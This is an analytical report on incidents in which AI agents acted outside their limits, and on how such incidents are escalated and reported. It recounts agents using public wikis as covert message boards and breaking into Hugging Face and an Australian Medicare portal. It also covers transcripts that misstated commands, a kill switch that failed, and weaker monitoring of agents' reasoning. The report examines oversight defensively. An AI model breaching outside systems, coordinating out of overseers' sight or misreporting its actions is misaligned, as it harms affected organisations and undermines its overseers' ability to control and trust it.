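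METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated misstated which commands an agent had run, though only on a small scale. OpenAI maintains that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. The two findings may concern different records. Even so, anyone who checks a colleague's report against an agent's transcript should also compare the transcript with records the agent could not edit, such as network logs.

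Critics wanted a more independent inquiry. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports the AI researcher David Krueger's view that groups like METR depend on the companies they examine for continued access. METR acknowledges that it knew its findings might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some judgements about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. It accepted no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

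The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has also called for companies to log agent incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. The most useful documents for investigating this incident would be the May team's messages and the on-call notes from 27 June, which a state investigation might obtain. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and that other states asked it to preserve internal documents.

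### Reports that warnings reached executives

OpenAI's report concedes only that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response", and does not say that anyone suppressed a warning. Journalists have since described staff warnings that the report leaves out.

According to a New York Times investigation, republished by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, two employees e-mailed top executives months before the intrusion with concerns that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the employees say that no extra safeguards followed. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the company takes all safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. The Times, which is suing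 OpenAI over copyright, did not name the employees, but its reporters saw the messages.

If this is right, the employees noticed the weakness and reported it to people with authority, who failed to act. However, their warning was about weak monitoring in general, and DT Next does not suggest that they had seen the message board. A general warning is easier to put off than a report that agents are on the internet now, but acting on it does more good, because better monitoring might have caught agents that no employee happened to see.

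Another incident makes the gap in knowledge at OpenAI harder to understand. Agents had also used the German wiki as a message board for about two months. Nolan reports that outside researchers found this stopped abruptly after people or systems linked to OpenAI visited the site. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, US senator Blumenthal (2026) notes that the researchers think OpenAI knew about the problem by June. If they are right, some staff knew about a message board outside the company at about the time responders found the one inside it. Anyone who received both reports would have had strong evidence that agents were using message boards habitually.

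According to Nolan, unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured them, which does not answer the claim about executives. Staff who are told to keep an incident from the public may also become more careful about whom they tell at work, including people who could stop the agents.

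Blumenthal asked when OpenAI learned that agents were using other sites and when it informed the board's Safety and Security Committee. He also quoted an OpenAI employee who had told *Time* that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". If incidents were common, on-call staff may have become used to them, which might help explain the advice on 27 June.

### The new rules for escalation

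If carried out, OpenAI's plan would address most of these failures. OpenAI is developing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, with a response for each level of severity. The examples include attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, which would cover both the May sighting and the June alert. OpenAI will use one protocol to triage and escalate both automated alerts and employees' observations. It will also specify which teams must join a response and who may pause agents, isolate systems, notify affected outsiders and approve a restart. Specifying who may approve a restart would help to avoid another like the one on 7 July, for which OpenAI names no decision-maker.

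OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after an automated monitor surfaces worrying activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If the teams can't conclusively determine within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the agents. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* describes this pause as automatic, but it depends on people. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests when nobody answers the page.

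On 27 June, staff let the test continue even though the alert was correct. Under the new pause rule, a correct alert at the highest level should lead to a pause, whether or not the behaviour looks tolerable. Even if staff had used both half-hours in full on 19 July, the rule would have led to a pause by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the stored secrets.

Pauses delay work, which will tempt people to dismiss alerts. Suppose monitors send 20 severe alerts a week and only one is real. If responders can rule out 15 of the 19 false alerts in time, they will pause agents five times a week, four of them unnecessarily. If each pause lasts three hours, the unnecessary ones waste 12 hours a week. A research team with a launch approaching will want responders to rule out more alerts. OpenAI could have somebody outside the team recheck a sample of the dismissed alerts.

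The plan is weaker for reports by employees. OpenAI states the 30-minute limits only for its monitors, and its Raising Concerns Policy sets no deadline for safety concerns either. A team that saw a message board today would still not know when to expect an answer. OpenAI could fix this by applying the same limits to employee reports of the listed behaviours. An ordinary company could do the same without building new monitoring, if someone on duty has authority to pause the agent.

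### Whether the changes work

OpenAI claims its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible because the monitoring covers agents' reasoning, and these agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI does not say how it tested the claim or how many false alarms the system raises. It also expanded the monitoring after studying this incident, so the system may not work as well on a different one.

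Even if the claim is true, it is only about noticing problems, not responding to them. The 27 June alert came two weeks before the break-in, and the 4 July outage came one week before. An extra page on 9 or 10 July would have helped only if the people who received it had responded differently from the staff on duty in June. The new pause rule could therefore matter more than the new monitoring.

Reading agents' reasoning may also become less useful. Nolan reports that OpenAI tested a newer model, Astra, and found a substantial decline in how much its reasoning reveals about possible misbehaviour. Systems that monitor actions and staff who notice odd results would then have to catch more misbehaviour.

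The evidence since August is mixed. In September OpenAI disclosed that its latest model had broken through new safeguards and reached the internet, and that a review had found earlier cases that nobody had detected (DT Next). Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* mentions a "kill switch" that failed to stop an agent. These incidents count against the containment measures, and the kill switch failure also raises doubts about whether responders can carry out a pause they have ordered.

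OpenAI found the earlier cases itself and paused training of its most advanced models. It also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised security concerns. This is the best sign so far that staff warnings can change a decision. But OpenAI was under pressure from legislators, investigators and the press at the time, so it is weak evidence of how an on-call engineer would treat an alert without that pressure. Better evidence would be the number of severe alerts and employee reports, how many led to a pause and how long that took.

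### The dismissals in October

Any improvement also depends on whether staff still want to report. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI accused the three of a pattern of misconduct in handling information, without disclosing the details.

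The three fired researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it fired him for how he communicated with METR, which was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor agents' reasoning, according to *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026). Balesni says OpenAI implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's e-mail. She says she had that access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it.

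OpenAI denies dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. It also says it agrees with the three researchers' recommendations and remains committed to outside evaluators, as KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports.

Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right, and most OpenAI employees probably can't either, but they still have to decide what to report. In a joint letter, the three write that the company's statements about the dismissals have made former colleagues "afraid to speak". The three are not neutral, but the fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, because staff don't know what those grounds were. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes them as saying they had acted within the norms of the time. An employee who thought those norms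 still applied may now avoid outside researchers altogether, or not write down an awkward observation.

OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish details about individuals. It could still tell all staff what information they may share with an outside reviewer, who must approve the sharing, and what they can safely put in a report about an agent.

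## How outsiders report an agent's behaviour, and what happens to their reports

An AI company can fire an employee who reports an agent, but it has no such power over a customer, a security researcher or a company its agent has broken into. Outsiders may also notice what nobody inside the company has. Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. But outsiders see little of an agent's work, and most of the channels they can use are meant for other kinds of complaint.

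### Five routes and what they accept

Suppose a customer downloads the package that the coding agent published and finds her e-mail address in it. She doesn't know that an agent built the package, let alone which developer made the agent's model.

If she did know, she might look for the feedback button in the developer's product. An ordinary user can send almost any complaint that way with little legal risk. But the company doesn't have to reply, and the button is usually for flagging a particular conversation. She can't flag one because she never had a conversation with the coding agent.

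She could also write to a company's security team. A security disclosure policy sets out where researchers should report a vulnerability (a weakness that an attacker could exploit) and what they may do to find one. Such policies usually include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who act in good faith and follow the rules. Researchers need this because probing a system can breach its terms of use or a law against hacking. The promise binds only the company that makes it, so if a researcher traces an agent's activity onto somebody else's server, that server's owner could still take legal action.

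Bug bounties pay for some of these reports and exclude others. When OpenAI opened its bounty in 2023, it excluded "model safety" problems, such as getting a model to produce harmful text, and directed people to a feedback form. In March 2026 it added a separate safety bounty that accepts some faults in agents. For example, it accepts cases where text planted by an attacker takes control of a user's agent, if the attack works at least half the time. Google's AI bounty, launched in October 2025, pays for reports of "rogue actions", in which an attacker gets a Google product to change someone's account or data. Google asks people to send complaints about what a model says through product feedback. Anthropic ran an invitation-only bounty in 2025 for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many questions at once.

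These programmes mainly look for attackers, and no attacker was involved in the stray file. A researcher also could not reproduce the fault on demand, because it depended on one company's tests and instructions. The security team may still help the customer because her address has leaked, but it would probably treat the leak as the problem and not ask why the agent ignored an instruction.

Regulators and the police are interested in harm and broken laws, whatever the cause, and have less use for near misses. A customer who reports to them may never get a reply. Laws that protect whistleblowing employees generally don't cover her, though she risks little by truthfully reporting harm to herself. Journalists will take any fault that makes a good story, but a minor one such as a stray file is unlikely to interest them. They also can't offer a safe harbour to someone who broke a contract to get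 the evidence.

| Route | Agent faults it suits | Faults it tends to exclude | Legal safety | Answer owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product feedback | Wrong answers, ignored instructions | Harm to people who don't use the product | Little risk in ordinary use | None |
| Security disclosure | Weaknesses an attacker could exploit | Misbehaviour without an attacker | Usually a safe harbour, from that company only | Usually an acknowledgement |
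| Bug bounty | Kinds of fault the company lists | Most jailbreaks, errors and faults that seldom recur | Usually a safe harbour within the programme's rules | Usually a decision on payment |
| Regulator or police | Harm, suspected breaches of law | Most near misses | Little risk for a truthful report | Often none |
| Press | Anything newsworthy | Small or dull faults | No safe harbour | None |

The customer can also report to a public database, which can preserve their account but can't stop the agent. Sidhu and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone and ranks its contributors on a leaderboard to encourage more reports.

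### A proposal to accept more kinds of flaw

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI that borrows from software security. It defines a flaw broadly, as conditions or behaviour that allow a breach of a policy on safety, security or unwanted effects. The policy can be implicit, so the stray file would count.

Under the proposal, reporters would use a standard form that identifies the system and its version, when the flaw appeared, what happened and which policy it breached. Developers would run disclosure programmes for a wide range of flaws and give a legal safe harbour to researchers who follow agreed rules. A shared centre would then pass each report to everyone it might affect, including other developers. Software companies already do this when several products contain the same faulty component. AI developers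 have a similar need because a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others.

One obvious objection is that developers could receive too many reports to check. If a developer gets 5,000 reports a month and each takes half an hour to check, the work takes 2,500 hours, or about 16 full-time staff. If the standard form lets software group the reports into 500 distinct flaws, the work falls to 250 hours, or fewer than two full-time staff. The form therefore partly addresses the objection, but only if reporters can fill it in.

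False reports from outsiders are harder to deal with than those from inside a company, where the safety team can check the log. An outsider often has only a screenshot, which they could have edited or misunderstood. A bounty also gives people a reason to send in doubtful cases. Developers could pay only for flaws they confirm and still read the other reports, though this takes staff time.

The third objection is that a report can teach others how to cause harm. A shared centre increases this risk in one respect, because more people see the details before the flaw is fixed. The centre could send the full method only to developers whose systems have the flaw, and publish a summary after the repair. Security researchers often give a company 90 days before they publish the details. That may be too long if the agent can repeat its mistake in the meantime, so the company should restrict the agent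 at once and use the 90 days for the permanent repair.

Companies have adopted parts of this since 2025. OpenAI's safety bounty accepts flaws that its first bounty excluded. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a standard safe-harbour promise for good-faith AI research that companies can choose to adopt. There seems to have been less progress on common forms and shared disclosure. In July 2026, Sidhu and colleagues still considered the lack of standard reporting requirements a significant gap.

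### What a report on an agent should contain

Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, found no standard for reporting security incidents that involve AI agents, so they drew one up with input from 23 experts in universities and industry. An agent's incident develops over many steps, in which the agent reads data, calls tools and perhaps gives work to other agents, whereas an incident with a simpler AI system may involve only one input and one output. An agent's components can also cause harm in combination even when each works as intended.

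Their list has 17 items. The table below groups most of them and applies them to the stray file.

| What the report should contain | In the case of the stray file | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and reasoning | The instruction to keep the file internal, and what the agent wrote when the tests failed | The company running the agent, perhaps with the model's developer |
| Data read and written, and where it came from | The list of accounts and the finished package | The company; the customer has only the package |
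| Autonomy allowed and autonomy used | Whether a person had to approve the release, and whether anyone really did | The company |
| Tools available and tools used | The upload tool, its version and the exact command | The company |
| Identity and delegation | Whose login the agent used, and who gave it the task | The company |
| Other agents and their messages | What a second agent wrote if it reviewed the release | The company |

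The customer can supply only part of one row, however careful she is, because almost everything on the list exists only in the records of whoever ran the agent. Even an organisation with excellent logs would see the commands that reached its server but not the task that prompted them, so it might not be able to tell an agent looking for an answer from a criminal looking for passwords.

It helps to distinguish the autonomy an agent is allowed from the autonomy it uses. A company may require a person to approve every release, but if that person approves 200 a day without looking, the agent is acting alone in practice. An outsider who reads the company's published rules would reasonably believe that somebody had checked each release.

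Pustozerova and colleagues wrote the list for incidents in which someone attacked an agent, though they suggest that the description of the agent could also be used when the agent caused the incident. They gathered expert opinion and did not test the list on a series of real incidents. They also leave open which items should be mandatory. A company that required all 17 items from everyone would turn away nearly every outsider. It would do better to ask outsiders what they saw, when and where, and fill in the rest from its logs.

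Some of their privacy advice also suits the company's report better than the outsider's. They recommend that standard reports avoid narrative text and use broad categories, so that readers can't identify the people or companies involved. But a customer who can't tell whether she has found a "tool misuse" or a "delegation failure" needs a box to describe what happened, and the company can choose the category later.

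Pustozerova and colleagues also warn that an attacker might cause an incident on purpose because the victim's mandatory report would reveal confidential information. They therefore want a company to disclose only part of the evidence it keeps. An agent might also alter its logs, so they want the evidence stored so that nobody can change it unnoticed. The EU AI Act requires companies to keep logs for at least six months, which Pustozerova and colleagues think may be too short for an attack that builds up slowly.

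### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI tested an agent by having it research public spending on medicine. The agent tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then found a way to run commands without a password on the server of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), it read internal program files and settings, then created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records.

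Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages, which the Australian government released on 23 November, to reconstruct what followed the breach. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, apparently did not notice it. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI began reviewing old agent runs and found the breach. Its security team had documented it by 12 August.

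OpenAI told the agency on 10 September, four weeks later. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts". HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a news aggregator's summary, says that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive about a week before the notification.

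When OpenAI did report the breach, it e-mailed an address meant for security tips from the public, so its report joined the same queue as any amateur researcher's. The e-mail arrived at 2.42 on a Thursday morning, and the agency's security team found it at 2.12 on Friday afternoon, during a daily check of the inbox. After the weekend the team began testing whether the weakness was real. It confirmed the weakness on Tuesday 15 September and took the portal offline at six that evening, more than five days after the e-mail arrived.

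The agency classed the incident as low impact, which was reasonable for the data involved because the portal held statistics rather than patients' files. OpenAI had presented the matter as a "security vulnerability", and the agency handled it as one by checking the vulnerability and fixing it. But it was more unusual that an AI agent had broken in while doing ordinary research. Nobody told Australia's AI Safety Institute until 19 September, after a ministerial adviser asked whether the agency had contacted it. The agency's security chief replied that staff had first worked on verifying and fixing the problem. With one extra question on a reporting form, about whether an AI agent had acted outside its instructions, a copy could have gone to the institute on the first day.

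By 18 September the minister's staff were also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach first. The security chief planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. The portal had been offline for three days by then, which weakened the case for staying silent to keep attackers from using the flaw. The public learned of the breach on 24 September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it.

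Marles first said that the agent's dealings with three other websites, including the health institute's, appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But the documents released in November include a failed attempt by the agent to get the institute's non-public data. A failed attempt may look like ordinary traffic to a site's owner, and only the agent's log would show what it was trying to do.

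### What the Australian inquiry heard

A parliamentary committee on AI questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's e-mail. He said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts, and had learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information".

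That lesson is sound, because by 12 August OpenAI could have sent a two-line warning with the date and the name of the server, and Services Australia could have taken the portal offline while OpenAI finished its inquiries. A false alarm would have left researchers without the statistics for a few days. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and update them regularly, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI was also reviewing tests dating back to November 2025. An organisation that keeps its logs for only six months could not check a warning about an incident that old.

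OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to notify anyone, and both said they would welcome a legal duty to do so, as The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports. The Australian Federal Police told the inquiry that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics. OpenAI's e-mail had reached a government agency, but as a technical notice in a technical inbox rather than a formal report of a crime.

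On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate review by its own agencies, but did not publish the review. Albanese told reporters that the recommendations included mandatory reporting of misaligned behaviour. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the text, which is weaker. The third recommendation only asks the government to "consider" mandatory reporting with time limits. The fourth asks it to explore ways to encourage timely reports of incidents and near misses, such as protection for AI developers and others who disclose them. The proposal is modelled on Australia's existing "limited use" rule, which restricts how the government may use what companies tell it about a cyber incident.

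Covering near misses would improve on laws that apply only after serious harm. Ministers plan to introduce the legislation in 2027 and have not decided how quickly a company would have to report.

### What people outside can and cannot see

People outside a company are good at reporting harm that affects them and that they can recognise. A customer knows her own e-mail address, for example, and a shopkeeper knows that he never ordered 400 chairs. Security researchers are good at finding weaknesses that they can reproduce and demonstrate to the company.

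Outsiders are much worse at noticing an agent that reads something and leaves. Services Australia had a security centre running day and night, but still depended on OpenAI to tell it about the intrusion. Outsiders also don't see the agent's failed attempts or the instructions it ignored. As Prendergast's model predicts, they have little reason to report a shortcut that worked in their favour.

Outsiders also can't see a pattern spread over many victims. By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving misaligned agents, and each could know about its own incidents at most. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open question whether the same failure in many places should count as one incident or many. An investigator should count it both ways, because the number of victims measures the harm and the shared cause determines what to repair.

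An outside report is most useful as the start of a search. If the customer gives the date and the package's name, the company can find the run, see why the agent added the file, and look for other runs where it did the same. OpenAI's search for past incidents covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age. A smaller company couldn't pay for that, but it has far fewer logs to read and can use one good report to decide where to begin.

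### Contractors who run the tests

Some outsiders, such as the contractors AI companies hire to test their models' hacking skills, see almost everything an agent does. They may have the agent's instructions, its commands and the network records. One contractor, Irregular, ran tests in which models from several companies entered outside systems.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. The earliest tests dated from April, so the public learned of them about three months later. Anadolu Agency, in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), adds that a malicious software package made by one of the models had run on 15 systems. Google's Gemini also got into the systems of three real companies during a security test in May, according to the Ukrainian news site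 bzh.life. The case was public by late September, when the site mentioned it in a report on the Medicare breach. The report does not specify whether the tester, Google or one of the three companies noticed first.

The order matters because a tester has reasons to keep quiet. The AI company pays the tester and may have bound it to secrecy, and if a test was misconfigured, the mistake may be the tester's own. The tester therefore resembles an agent's owner more than a neutral witness. The AI company has its own reasons for delay, as the Medicare case showed. Only the organisation whose system the agent entered has a strong interest in hearing quickly, and it has no contract with the tester or the AI company.

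A contract for such tests should therefore set out in advance what the contractor must do if something goes wrong. It could require the contractor to stop the test and warn both the AI company and the affected organisation within a day, even if the facts are incomplete, and state that the secrecy clause does not apply to that warning. It should also require the contractor to preserve the logs. If the contractor tells only its client, and the client takes a month to validate the facts, the affected organisation may be running a malicious package all that time.

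A legal duty might work better than a contractual one, which the contractor and the AI company could agree to waive if fulfilling it would embarrass them both. Australia's fourth recommendation covers "others" besides developers, so it could give contractors some protection if the final law includes them. Until then, a small testing firm that warns a third party against its client's wishes risks losing its next contract.
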